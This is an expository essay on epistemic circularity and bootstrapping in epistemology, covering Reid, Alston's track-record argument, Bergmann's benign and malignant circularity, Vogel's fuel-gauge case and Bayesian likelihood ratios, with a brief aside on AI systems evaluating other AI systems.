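# Epistemic circularity and bootstrapping: judging a source by its own word

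## Testimony, reliability and reasons for trust

People get most of their beliefs about history, medicine or distant places from what others tell them, and much of the rest from the senses, memory and instruments. Judging how far to trust one of these sources requires evidence about it, and sometimes the only available evidence comes from the source itself. An argument is epistemically circular when it supports a source's reliability with premises that the arguer accepts only by relying on that source. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask when such evidence is worthless and when it carries some weight.

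Suppose a woman finds her parked car dented. A passing stranger tells her that a white delivery van hit it. She is unsure whether to believe him, so she asks whether he is honest. He says he is. She believes him and, because she now thinks he is honest, also believes what he said about the van.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in *Judgment*, an essay of 1785, that trying to prove by reasoning that human reason does not deceive is like trying to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. Asking him would be ridiculous because, as *Epistemic Circularity* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he would call himself honest whether he was or not. Reid's target was Descartes, who had tried to show that his faculties were trustworthy by proving that a God who is no deceiver gave them to him. But Descartes needed those same faculties to follow the proof. The American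 philosopher William Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, quotes Reid's verdict that all such reasoning about our faculties amounts to "taking their own testimony for their veracity".

The two halves of Reid's comparison differ because the car's owner can consult other sources. She can ask people who know the passer-by, or search the dent for white paint. Someone who doubts all of his faculties at once has no other source to consult, and Reid concluded that people must simply go on trusting their faculties. He did not distrust testimony in general either. He held that children rightly believe what others tell them long before they could have checked anyone's record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the modern dispute over reductionism to his disagreement with David Hume. Reductionism is the view that trust in testimony must draw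 its justification from other sources.

### Sources and their reliability

A *source* is anything whose reports or outputs people form beliefs from. Someone who looks across a room and believes that there is a chair in it is using sight as a source, and someone who recalls what she had for breakfast is using memory. A bathroom scale, a neighbour and an AI system that answers questions are also sources. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, has something slightly narrower in mind, a person's habit of responding to a certain kind of experience with a certain kind of belief. He points out that a source can be defined widely or narrowly. Sense perception as a whole is a wide source, and the visual appearance of a typewriter in front of someone is a narrow one. This choice affects how reliable the source turns out to be, including when the source is a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of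 Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who speak accurately about their own taste in music but much less accurately about politics.

*Testimony* is what a speaker tells a hearer, when the hearer takes it as a reason for belief. It includes everyday remarks as well as statements in court, so a friend who mentions that he has bought a puppy is giving testimony. The term can be extended to a fuel gauge or an AI system. A gauge can be wrong, but it cannot lie as a person can. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists the hearer's risks as lies, deception, error and poor or misleading expression, so even an honest speaker may be unreliable.

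Testimony is only one way a hearer can learn from a speaker. If a friend says hoarsely over the telephone that she has a cold, the hearer has both her word and the sound of her voice as evidence. He could rely on the sound even if he thought her a habitual liar. When a source reports on itself, it is easy to confuse believing what it reports with drawing conclusions from the fact that it gave that report.

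*Reliability* is a source's tendency to give true reports in the conditions in which it is normally used. Alston distinguishes this tendency from the source's track record. A new thermometer may be reliable even though nobody has taken a reading from it. A station clock that stopped at ten past four is not reliable, yet a commuter who looked at it only at ten past four would have seen only correct readings. As Alston says, a good record under normal conditions is strong evidence of reliability, but an unrepresentative record can mislead. Because the definition covers only normal conditions, eyesight can be reliable even though it fails in the dark and an all-powerful demon could in principle make it fail everywhere.

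### Justified belief, knowledge and defeat

*Justification* is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two ways of hearing that one's favourite team won last night. If the news comes from a friend whom the hearer knows to be a highly reliable sports reporter, the hearer's belief is clearly justified. If it comes from a stranger about whom the hearer knows nothing good or bad, it is much less clear whether the belief is justified, and theories of testimony disagree about this case.

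Philosophers also disagree about what justification demands. On one conception, which Alston favours, a belief is justified only if the person formed it in a reliable way. On another, it is enough that the person has neglected no intellectual duty and deserves no blame. Suppose a driver's speedometer broke overnight and he has had no hint of the fault. He glances at it and believes that he is doing fifty. His belief may well be justified on the second conception, but it is not on the first, because a broken speedometer is not a reliable guide to speed. The disagreement matters for circular arguments because, if Alston is right, anyone who claims that a belief is justified also claims, knowingly or not, that its source is reliable.

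Being justified in a belief is a state a person can be in, while justifying a belief is something she does by producing an argument. In Alston's example, the way an angry colleague looks, talks and acts may give someone adequate reason to believe that he is angry, even if she cannot say which features of his manner gave him away and so cannot construct an argument from them. People rarely argue for what they believe, so if justification always required an argument, very few beliefs would be justified. Alston suspects that neglecting this distinction explains much of epistemic circularity's bad reputation.

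Knowledge requires more than justified belief, since a justified belief can be false. Even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose a traveller looks at the stopped station clock at exactly ten past four, the time it shows, and forms a true belief about the time. She had every reason to trust a station clock, but she was right by luck, and most philosophers would deny that she knew the time. Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, therefore distinguishes two objections to accepting a source's own account of its reliability. A person who does so may fail to gain knowledge, and she may fail to gain even justification. Barnett sets out to explain the second problem, which is more serious because someone without justification plausibly lacks knowledge too.

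A *defeater* is a reason that cancels another reason. In the puppy example, if the hearer visits the flat and finds no trace of a dog, she has a reason to think that what her friend told her is false. If she learns instead that he has been telling everyone tall stories all week for a bet, she has no evidence about the dog either way, but his word is no longer a reason to believe there is one. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If she then discovers that someone else with the same name made the bet, his word counts again. Philosophers therefore usually speak of *undefeated* defeaters, and reductionists about testimony and their opponents agree that a hearer who has one is not justified in believing what she hears.

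A reason to think a source unreliable is a defeater for every belief that rests on that source alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one plausible view is that a circular argument can never restore their justification. Suppose the car's owner learns that the passer-by has been convicted of perjury. If he assures her that he has since reformed, she has only his word for it, which she now has reason to doubt. Before she learned of the conviction, she had no reason to suspect him and simply didn't know whether he was reliable. Cases of ignorance like this are harder for theories of justification, and they are where the bootstrapping problem arises, in which someone builds a track record for a source from the source's own reports.

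### How far a report should move a belief

So far testimony has either counted or failed to count, but reasons come in degrees, and a small piece of probability theory measures them. Begin with how probable a claim is before the evidence comes in. This is its *prior* probability, and the *prior odds* are that probability divided by the probability that the claim is false. A claim as likely to be true as false has prior odds of 1 to 1, or "even" odds. Next comes the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, the odds once the evidence is in:

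posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With H for the claim, E for the evidence and P(E | H) for the probability of E given H, the same rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds form of Bayes' theorem follows from the standard form, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H cancels P(E).

In the dented car example, suppose that only two firms deliver in the street, one with white vans and one with blue, that they send equal numbers, and that one of their vans certainly hit the car. The prior odds that the van was white are then even. Suppose also that the passer-by is right about a van's colour 90% of the time, whichever colour it is, and that he says "white". The probability that he would say this is 0.9 if the van was white and 0.1 if it was blue, since he would then be mistaken.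 The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1 and the probability that the van was white is 9/10.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 200 such accidents, 100 involve a white van and 100 a blue one. The witness says "white" in 90 of the white-van cases and, wrongly, in 10 of the blue-van cases. He is therefore right in 90 of the 100 cases where he says "white".

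The hearer's degree of confidence matches the witness's reliability only because the prior odds were even. If there is one white van on the street for every 99 blue ones, the odds after the same report from the same witness are 1/99 × 9, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. His report still raises the probability of a white van about eightfold, from 1%, but the claim was so improbable beforehand that he is more likely to be mistaken.

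It matters in the example that the witness is right 90% of the time whichever colour the van is. In a town where nine vans in ten are white, a second witness who says "white" about every van is also right 90% of the time. But he would have said "white" whatever the colour, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his report leaves the odds unchanged. A high rate of correct answers therefore doesn't show that a source's reports have any value as evidence, because one also needs to know what the source would have reported if the truth had been different.

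Reid's remark fits this pattern. If honest and dishonest men both answer "yes" when asked whether they are honest, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 1, and the car's owner should be as confident of the man's honesty after asking as she was before. She could learn something from a question that liars tended to fumble, even though the answer would still come from the man himself.

The figure of 90% was given in the example with the two firms, but a real hearer has to estimate it. She might compare the witness's past reports with what she saw herself, relying on her own eyesight to assess his. Or she might ask people who know him, but then she needs some estimate of how reliable they are. If she can do neither, his own reports may be her only evidence about him.

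People who take advice from AI systems are often in a similar position. They ask questions about medicine, law or computer code whose answers they cannot check, and often that is why they ask. Those who build and deploy the systems face a similar difficulty on a larger scale. The outputs can be too numerous for people to read or too technical for them to judge, so they increasingly use one AI system to assess another. When the assessing system reports that an advisor's answers are correct 95% of the time, that figure is itself testimony from an AI system. How much it should raise confidence in the advisor depends on how likely the assessor would have been to report the same figure about a bad advisor, and a reader of the report may have no way to find that out except by consulting another AI system.

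## Alston on arguing for a source by relying on it

The owner of the dented car could test the passer-by's word by looking for white paint. If she then wondered whether she had seen correctly, she could look again or run a finger along the dent, but she would still be relying on her senses. Alston asked what follows when every check on a source relies on that same source, with sense perception as his main example. His answer was more favourable than Reid's remark about the honest man would suggest. He concluded that an argument that relies on perception can justify someone in believing that perception is reliable, although it is useless for some other purposes.

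### A track record for the senses

The simplest way to support a source is to point to its successes. Suppose a friend glances out of the kitchen window and believes that there is a goldfinch outside, and there is one. Alston imagines a large, carefully chosen sample of such cases, set out as a track-record argument:

- On one occasion someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was a goldfinch outside.
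- On another occasion someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree ahead, and there was a tree ahead.
- The list continues in the same way, and 97% of the beliefs on it turn out to be true.
- Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

This argument is an ordinary generalisation from a sample, but we have to rely on sense perception to establish the second half of each premise. To find out whether there really was a goldfinch outside, someone has to look.

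Instruments don't remove the need for observation. A camera could keep a continuous record of the view from the window, but someone would have to look at the photographs. If a second instrument read the photographs and a third recorded its output, someone would still have to read a display. Replacing observation with theory doesn't help either. Astronomers worked out that Neptune existed, and where it was, before anyone had seen it. Alston imagines a science of ecology exact enough to show, in the same way, that a goldfinch was outside the window at a given moment. But ecologists would have built that science on observations, and they would need more observations of the garden to apply it.

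Other arguments appeal to what people achieve with their senses. They predict events, they control many of them, and independent observers generally agree about what is in front of them. This would be hard to explain if perception were inaccurate. Alston accepts that this success is a sign of reliability, but he asks how anyone knows about it. People learn that a prediction came true by observing the outcome, and that other observers agree by listening to them.

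The circularity is sometimes less obvious. Some philosophers have argued that people could not share a language without reliable senses, and could not ask whether their senses are reliable without a language, so the fact that we can ask shows that our senses are reliable. Alston replies that this argument assumes that people acquire language through their senses. We know that humans are not born speaking only because we have observed them.

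Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. A bathroom scale is not basic, because its owner can test it with a bag of flour of known weight. Sense perception probably is basic, and Alston thinks it plausible that memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are too. Whether testimony is basic is disputed. Alston does not claim to have proved that any source is basic. For all he has shown, an argument from reason alone, like Descartes', might vindicate the senses. He asks what follows if no such argument succeeds.

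### Assuming a conclusion without stating it

An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is also one of its premises. "The witness is honest, therefore the witness is honest" is valid, but nobody could use it to establish that he is honest. The track-record argument is not logically circular, because none of its premises is that perception is reliable. Its premises are about goldfinches, trees and people's beliefs about them.

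According to Alston, someone who forms beliefs by looking assumes in practice that looking is a good way to form beliefs, even if she has never put that thought into words. If a critic kept asking why he should accept that there was a goldfinch outside, she would eventually have to say that people can generally trust their eyes. If the critic sincerely denied this, he could not consistently accept her premises, so her argument would give him no reason to change his mind.

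Epistemic circularity depends on the arguer's situation as well as on the argument. Creatures that could detect goldfinches without using their senses could argue from the same premises that sense perception is reliable, without circularity. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva 2016) therefore defines epistemic circularity relative to a person: an argument is circular for her if there is at least one premise she would not have been justified in believing without using the source. Suppose two nurses argue from identical lists of temperatures that a thermometer is accurate. If one took the patients' true temperatures from that thermometer and the other took them from a different one, only the first nurse's argument is circular.

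### How the argument could still justify its conclusion

Logical circularity ruins an argument, and the natural suspicion is that epistemic circularity does too. To test the suspicion, Alston lists what someone needs in order to justify a belief by means of an argument:

- (A) She is justified in believing the premises.
- (B) The premises, if true, are a good reason to think that the conclusion is at least likely to be true.
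- (C) She knows, or is justified in believing, that the premises support the conclusion in this way.
- (D) Her inference gives the conclusion justification, and would be enough to justify it even if nothing else did.

Alston does not think that (C) is necessary, but he grants it for the sake of argument. The circularity does not affect (B), since a large and varied sample supports a generalisation however it was gathered, but it does threaten (D). Suppose that someone had to be justified in believing perception reliable *before* she could be justified in believing that there was a goldfinch outside. She would need justification for the conclusion before she had her premises, so the inference could not supply it. If every argument for the reliability of perception is circular, she could never have acquired that earlier justification. She would then fail (A) as well, and no one's perceptual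 beliefs would be justified.

Alston's solution is the principle that if a person believes something because it appears to her senses to be so, and she has no overriding reason to the contrary, she is justified in believing it. On this principle, someone who sees the goldfinch in the ordinary way is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has never considered how reliable eyesight is. In practice she assumes that it is reliable, but she need not be justified in assuming this. Her belief that perception is reliable can therefore start out unjustified and become justified when she infers it from the sample.

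Other principles would work equally well, as long as they do not require a person to be justified in believing that perception is reliable before she can be justified in believing what she sees. Alston's conclusion is conditional. He aims to show only that the track-record argument's circularity does not prevent it from justifying belief in the reliability of perception, not that the argument does justify that belief.

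Alston also considers what happens when the arguer notices the circle. She may well feel that she is going through a charade, assuming a principle to get some premises and then using the premises to support the principle. Alston answers that she may lose confidence in the argument, and may even decline to draw the conclusion, but if she does draw it, her belief is justified however shaky she feels. This is harder to accept than the rest of his case. If noticing the circle gave her a reason to distrust her premises, it would be a defeater, and his principle applies only to people who have no overriding reason to the contrary. He needs to show that her unease is only a feeling and gives her no such reason.

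### Whether perceptual beliefs need earlier support

Everything so far depends on the claim that perceptual beliefs can be justified without prior justification for believing perception reliable. Alston defends this claim with a regress argument. Suppose that the goldfinch's appearance is not enough, and that the person at the window must also be justified in believing that beliefs formed from such appearances are generally true. By the same reasoning, the appearance and that justified belief together are not enough unless she is also justified in believing that beliefs with *this* combined support are generally true. Adding that belief gives her a larger combination, which needs a further principle, and so on without end. At some point it must be enough that her belief has certain support, whether or not she is justified in thinking the support adequate. Since the demand for further justification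 has to stop somewhere, Alston asks why it should not stop at the start, with the appearance alone.

The regress shows that the demand cannot apply at every level, but it is less clear that it cannot apply at the first level. Lynch and Silva mention Stewart Cohen and Roger White, who hold that people have a default justification for believing their senses reliable, which they don't need to earn by argument. If so, everyone meets the demand from the outset, and it doesn't threaten perceptual beliefs. Alston would then be wrong about the track-record argument, because its conclusion would have been justified all along. Alston quickly rejects such unargued justification. In his view, the reliability of perception is not self-evident, and people who think it is have confused self-evidence with a strong inclination to accept something without question. He may be right about that, but a default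 justification need not consist in self-evidence.

Some critics argue that Alston's assumption must be false because of what it implies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Fumerton: "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" Fumerton thinks that letting people do this refutes a theory of justification. The intuition is strongest for simpler sources than perception, such as a fuel gauge that the driver has checked only against its own readings.

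But rejecting the assumption also causes problems. Suppose that a source can give people knowledge only if they already know, independently of it, that it is reliable. To learn that it is reliable, they need to know that some of its reports are true, and for that they need another source, whose reliability they must also know independently. People have a limited number of sources, so they eventually return to one they have already used. This is the ancient *problem of the criterion*, and it threatens to leave them with no knowledge at all. On these grounds, the philosopher Bergmann argues in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* that many philosophers share Alston's commitment, because anyone who allows that some beliefs are justified without support from further beliefs must also allow some circular justification. That makes Alston's assumption hard to give up, though someone who shares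 Fumerton's intuition could reply that every available theory has an unwelcome consequence.

### What the argument cannot do

Alston concedes two limits. The first is that the track-record argument could not rationally persuade someone who rejects perception even in practice, if there could be such a person, because he would reject every premise about goldfinches and trees. It can help someone who relies on his senses every day but has never endorsed the statement that they are reliable, because he accepts the premises and can reason from them to the conclusion. In 1986 Alston wrote that even a person in Descartes' position, who goes on using his senses while wondering whether he has any good reason to trust them, can legitimately use the argument to assure himself that he does.

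Alston later sounded less sure. Lynch and Silva draw attention to a passage in *Beyond "Justification"* (2006), where he points out that the argument succeeds only if perception is in fact reliable. He admits that saying so "is not going to help anyone who is unsure about the matter". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, since Descartes' doubter is unsure about this very matter.

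The other limit appears when someone wants not just to be justified but to *show* that she is, leaving no premise unexamined. Alston calls this goal *full reflective justification*. A belief has it only when someone has argued for the belief and, in turn, for every premise of that argument, and has left no question open about any of them.

Suppose she sets out to show that she is justified in believing perception reliable. She offers the track record, and so has to show that she is justified in believing the reports in it, for instance that there was a goldfinch outside. To do that she cites the principle that a belief based on how things appear to the senses is justified if there is no overriding reason against it. Now she must show that she is justified in accepting the principle. Since Alston ties justification to reliability, anyone who asserts the principle is also asserting that perception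 is reliable. To show that she is justified in accepting the principle, she therefore has to take as a premise that she is justified in believing perception reliable. Written out from premise to conclusion, her reasoning is:

1. She is justified in believing that perception is reliable.
2. Therefore, she is justified in accepting the principle about perceptual beliefs.
3. Therefore, she is justified in believing that there was a goldfinch outside, along with the rest of the track record.
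4. Therefore, she is justified in believing that perception is reliable.

The argument's last line repeats its first, so it is logically circular, and Alston agrees that this is fatal. A harmless practical assumption became a premise because the arguer insisted on defending everything she relied on. The derivation depends on Alston's view that justification requires reliability, which he admits is controversial. If that view is wrong, he says, epistemic circularity does even less harm than he claims.

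Alston then generalises the result. If a source is not basic, a fully reflective defence of it has to appeal to other sources, which need defending too. Since there are only so many sources, the defence soon reaches a basic one or returns to one already used. So no belief can have full reflective justification. He compares this to tying things down with ropes. A person can tie down any particular belief as firmly as she likes, but she cannot also tie down the rope that holds it, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

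This limit matters less than it may seem to. Alston acknowledges that a demand to defend every premise of every defence would lead to an infinite regress even if no argument were epistemically circular. He thinks his four-step chain is still useful because it shows how quickly the attempt fails. This helps the sceptic only if he can show that a belief needs full reflective justification to be justified at all, which Alston denies.

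### The crystal ball

Suppose a man makes forecasts by gazing into a crystal ball, checks each one by gazing again, and finds that the ball has an excellent record. On Alston's account, if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, the man is justified in his premises, and his argument justifies him in concluding that it is reliable. Alston raised this difficulty himself in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993). People who ask whether a source is reliable want to know which sources they can reasonably trust. To tell them that a source can prove its reliability if it is reliable, he wrote, "is to offer a stone instead of bread", because the same is true of any source.

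The encyclopedia's entry calls this puzzling, since Alston had already granted that a circular argument can show that perception is reliable. It suggests that he was using "show" in two ways. Someone shows a conclusion in the *epistemic* sense if she has a good argument for it with justified premises. She shows it in the *dialectical* sense if her audience also accepts that the argument is sound. If perception is reliable, the track-record argument shows this in the epistemic sense, but a doubter will accept only that *if* perception is reliable, the argument shows it. On this reading, the crystal-ball objection doesn't refute Alston's original claim but limits how it can be used.

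Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, thinks the problem is more serious. Alston's account is a form of *reliabilism*, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source. Bondy observes that arguing in a circle from a source's record is itself a way of forming beliefs, and that people can do it with tea leaves and gut feelings as easily as with eyesight. Because it would often lead them to false conclusions, it is unreliable, and by reliabilism's standard even its true conclusions are unjustified. An opponent might answer that people can also argue in this way for many reliable sources. Bondy replies that this does not make it likely that *most* conclusions reached this way are true.

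Hilary Kornblith, a reliabilist, had offered a different defence, based on a person who is unconsciously sensitive to reliability and argues in a circle only for sources that are in fact reliable. Bondy accepts that her conclusions are justified, but attributes this to her sensitivity rather than her arguments. He compares her to the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who could play very well with a bad stick without that making the stick a good one.

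Bondy's objection depends on how broadly one describes a way of forming beliefs. If the argument for perception counts as the same kind of reasoning as the crystal-gazer's, that kind of reasoning is unreliable. If the kind includes only circular arguments for perception, and perception is reliable, its conclusion is always true. Unless Alston has a principled reason to prefer the narrower description, he would seem to be choosing it because it suits him.

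The later part of the 1993 book can supply such a reason, although Alston's main purpose there is to change the question. Since nobody can argue for a basic source without circularity, he asks whether it is reasonable in practice to keep using the sources people already have. He answers that it is reasonable to keep using a way of forming beliefs that is firmly established in a society, unless it persistently contradicts itself or better-established practices. People would find it very hard to abandon such a practice and would gain nothing by doing so, because they could not defend its replacement without circularity either. A person who finds it reasonable to use a source is also committed to regarding it as reliable, since it would make no sense to form beliefs in a way she took to be unreliable.

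Alston adds that an established practice has a stronger claim if it provides *significant self-support*. By using their senses, people have learned to predict and control events, and have found out how eyes and ears work and why they can be expected to deliver accurate information. All of this evidence depends on perception, but perception might have failed to provide it. Predictions might have gone wrong as often as right, and a second look might regularly have contradicted the first. A man who confirms each vision in a crystal ball simply by having it again runs little risk of such failure. Alston therefore has a principled way to separate circular arguments in which the source could have failed from those in which it could not.

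The reply rules out some of perception's rivals, but not all of them. A society could establish a practice that was coherent but useless, and in *Perceiving God* (1991) Alston used the same standard to defend basing beliefs about God on religious experience. Bergmann considers a gazer whose beliefs are consistent, confirm one another and conflict with nothing he knows from other sources. He concedes that this gazer could copy everything a defender of perception says. The defender can still insist that her beliefs meet the conditions for justification and that the gazer's only seem to, but she may have no way of showing him this by standards they both accept.

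### When the source is already in doubt

Bergmann nevertheless thinks that philosophers judge circular arguments too harshly because they concentrate on the worst cases. He and others distinguish *malignant* from *benign* circularity, and for him the difference depends on the state of mind of the person using the argument. Suppose a guest at a party learns that someone has put a hallucinogen in her drink. She looks around the room, sees nothing odd, and concludes that her eyes are working normally. Her argument is worthless because she now has a defeater for its premises. A guest with no such worry could reason in the same way and, according to Bergmann, come to know that her eyes are reliable.

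Whether a circular argument can help someone depends on how strongly she doubts the source. If she believes the source is unreliable, the argument cannot help her. Bergmann holds that the same is true if she merely suspends judgement about it, though Frederick Schmitt disagrees. If she only entertains the thought that the source might be unreliable, and the thought doesn't shake her, the argument can still help. Bergmann is therefore stricter than Alston was in 1986. On Bergmann's view, the help Alston offered Descartes' doubter fails if the doubter is sincerely perplexed enough to suspend judgement.

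Bergmann can be strict because he thinks that ordinary people hardly ever doubt their senses in this way. Reed (2006), in *Epistemic circularity squared?*, objects that Bergmann's view is undermined not only by the doubts people actually have but also by doubts they *should* have. In the party example, a guest who hears about the drink, shrugs and goes on trusting her eyes has no doubts, but it would be odd if her carelessness made her argument better than that of a guest who took the warning seriously.

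Bergmann can account for the careless guest. In a 2006 formulation that Lynch and Silva cite, he rules out circular arguments for anyone who doubts the source or should doubt it. He then needs to explain when a person should doubt a source. A warning about the drink is clearly reason enough. If the bare possibility of error were also enough, everyone should doubt perception, and no circular argument would be benign. If it is not enough, Bergmann's distinction between benign and malignant arguments survives, but someone has to say which reasons stronger than bare possibility and weaker than a warning are sufficient. An obvious candidate is learning that one has never had any independent evidence for the source. If that is sufficient, it would make many arguments that Bergmann counts as benign malignant.

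Bergmann, following Reid, holds that people know their faculties are reliable without inferring it from anything. Reed's second complaint is that he finds no plausible explanation of how they could. In Reed (2012), *Knowledge, doubt, and circularity*, he brings a related charge against the philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose theory of knowledge also permits epistemic circularity. Reed argues that a position that depends on circular support cannot provide the kind of intellectual stability Descartes wanted beliefs to have.

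### Answering someone who trusts a different source

Lynch and Silva accept, at least provisionally, that circular arguments can justify beliefs, and ask what problems this raises. They begin with arguments between people. To defend a source against a challenger, one has to give him a reason for trusting it that he could recognise as a reason by his own standards, not merely have a reason oneself. Only circular arguments are available for basic sources, and a circular argument gives no such reason to a person who is challenging the source. So nobody can defend a basic source against a challenge.

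People may be justified in beliefs they cannot defend, so this is not an argument for scepticism. Lynch and Silva compare it to discovering that one could never defend one's basic moral principles to anyone. Nobody has to answer every critic, but people who make decisions together need to be able to give one another reasons at least some of the time. The problem may not arise often in practice, since hardly anyone rejects perception entirely, and people who disagree about one source usually share enough other sources to argue from.

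Their second argument concerns justification itself and uses two imaginary women. When Susan seems to see a lake, she believes that there is one. When Sally seems to see a lake, she believes that there is *no* lake and that she is in a computer simulation of one. Sally always acts as if the lake were there, so she gets on well. When the two women compare notes, they realise that at least one of them must be forming beliefs unreliably. Susan has read Alston and produces a track-record argument for her own way of forming beliefs. She then realises that Sally could do the same, and this troubles her so much that she suspends judgement about whether her senses are reliable.

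Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for suspending judgement about whether to trust her senses. But suppose Alston is right and her argument justifies her in believing that her senses are reliable. Having studied his paper, she is also justified in believing that she has this justification. Lynch and Silva hold that a justified belief is always blameless, so she blamelessly believes she has justification for trusting her senses while blamelessly suspending judgement about whether to trust them. Yet they also hold that nobody can blamelessly withhold a belief they think they have justification for, since doing so seems a kind of hypocrisy. One of these claims must be false, and they suggest that it may be Alston's.

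Bergmann's distinction offers a solution to the puzzle, because Susan has suspended judgement and her circularity is therefore malignant. Lynch and Silva reply that the puzzle would return if, instead of suspending judgement, she merely became less confident than she thought she had justification to be. They also deny that meeting Sally obliges Susan to suspend judgement. Sally has given her no reason to think Sally's method is reliable, and Susan could have worked out beforehand that her own method and a conflicting one cannot both be reliable. If that thought alone obliged people to suspend judgement, circular arguments would be useless to almost anyone reflective enough to construct one.

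A weaker point in their argument is the inference that Susan is blameless in holding two attitudes *together* because she is blameless in holding each. That does not generally follow. Someone may be blameless in accepting either of two invitations for Saturday evening, but not in accepting both. A defender of Alston could say that Susan may suspend judgement about her senses if Sally has shaken her confidence in them, provided that Susan also stops believing that she has justification for trusting them. This would remove the contradiction, but it would also mean that Susan can blamelessly give up the conclusion of an argument that, according to Alston, still justifies it.

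## Bootstrapping a track record from a source's own reports

Alston's track-record argument was about sense perception, which nobody can check without using perception. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who reasons in much the same way about her fuel gauge. Almost everyone who has discussed the case thinks her reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about what the flaw is.

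The driver, Roxanne, has a gauge that works well, but she has no reason to believe that it does or that it doesn't. She cannot see into the tank or remember when she last filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. Since she can also see what the gauge reads, she concludes that it was correct. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and no errors, so she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

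### Why the case threatens reliabilism

Vogel meant the case to refute reliabilism. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* examines a version of the theory in which a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a highly reliable process and the believer has no defeater for it. Roxanne's beliefs seem to pass this test at every step. She sees what the gauge reads, and her eyesight is reliable. She bases her beliefs about the tank on the reading, which is also a reliable process because the gauge works. She then deduces that the reading matches the tank, and valid deduction never leads from truths to a falsehood. Finally, she generalises from her record, which reliabilists usually count as reliable if the record is long enough. By this standard, she is justified in believing that her gauge is reliable, although she has never compared it with anything else.

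A reliabilist could try treating Roxanne's ignorance about the gauge as a defeater. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects that this would go against the spirit of the theory. Much of reliabilism's appeal is that a source can justify people's beliefs even if they have never considered whether it is reliable.

Bootstrapping does not require generalising from past readings, so objecting that ten readings are too few does not solve the problem. Titelbaum describes a variant in which Roxanne knows from the start that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. On the first day she believes that the tank is full, sees that the gauge reads "full", and deduces from this one reading that the gauge is not always wrong and must therefore be always right.

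### Easy knowledge

As Anthony Brueckner recounts in *Bootstrapping, evidentialist internalism, and rule circularity* (2013), Vogel first raised bootstrapping as a problem for reliabilism and similar theories. Stewart Cohen criticized him for this and argued in 2002 that the problem affects many other theories too. Cohen stated a principle, which he called KR, that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable. Rejecting KR allows for what Cohen called *basic knowledge*, which a person gets from a source before she knows it is reliable. She can then use the source's reports to work out that it is reliable, and Cohen thought this made knowledge of a source's reliability far too easy to acquire.

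Many philosophers who reject reliabilism still accept basic knowledge. Some hold, for instance, that if an object looks red to someone, that is enough to justify her in believing it is red, unless she has reason to doubt it. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, shows how such a person could test her colour vision with a pack of cards. The first card looks red, so she believes it is red and concludes that it is the way it looks. She does the same for every other card and infers that her colour vision is reliable.

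Cohen's own example needs only one object. A table looks red to a man, so he believes that it is red. Since a red table is not white, he concludes that he is not looking at a white table under red light. But a white table under red light would have looked the same. In 2005 Cohen added a conversation in which his son accepts that his father knows there is no trick lighting and only wonders how he knows. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not white and lit by red lights. Cohen found this answer unsatisfactory even though the son was not challenging his father's claim to know.

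McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, uses a distinction from Martin Davies to explain why the son is dissatisfied. Someone deciding what to believe who notices that something follows from her beliefs should accept it or reconsider them. Someone settling a question treats it as open, so she should not rely on evidence that she could trust only if the answer were yes. According to McBride, the son wants to know how his father settled the question of the lighting, but the father has shown only that his beliefs fit together. Roxanne starts with no view about her gauge, so she too has a question to settle.

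### How much ten matches are worth

Suppose that Roxanne lowers a dipstick into the tank every day after reading the gauge, and has good reason to trust the dipstick. The gauge has five positions, from "empty" to "full" in quarters, and on all ten days the dipstick agrees with it. A gauge that picked its position at random would be right one time in five. The probability that it would be right on ten days running is

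(1/5)^10 = 1/9,765,625

or about one in ten million. If a reliable gauge is right 99.9% of the time, its probability of ten correct readings is 0.999^10, or about 99%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99 × 9,765,625, or roughly 9.7 million. Even if Roxanne had begun by thinking that the gauge was a thousand times more likely to be guessing than to be reliable, she would end with odds of about 9,700 to 1 that it was reliable.

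Ten matches all but rule out random readings, but they are much weaker evidence that the gauge is excellent rather than fairly good. A gauge that is right 90% of the time would produce ten correct readings in a row about 35% of the time, so the likelihood ratio favoring an excellent gauge over a fairly good one is only about 2.8.

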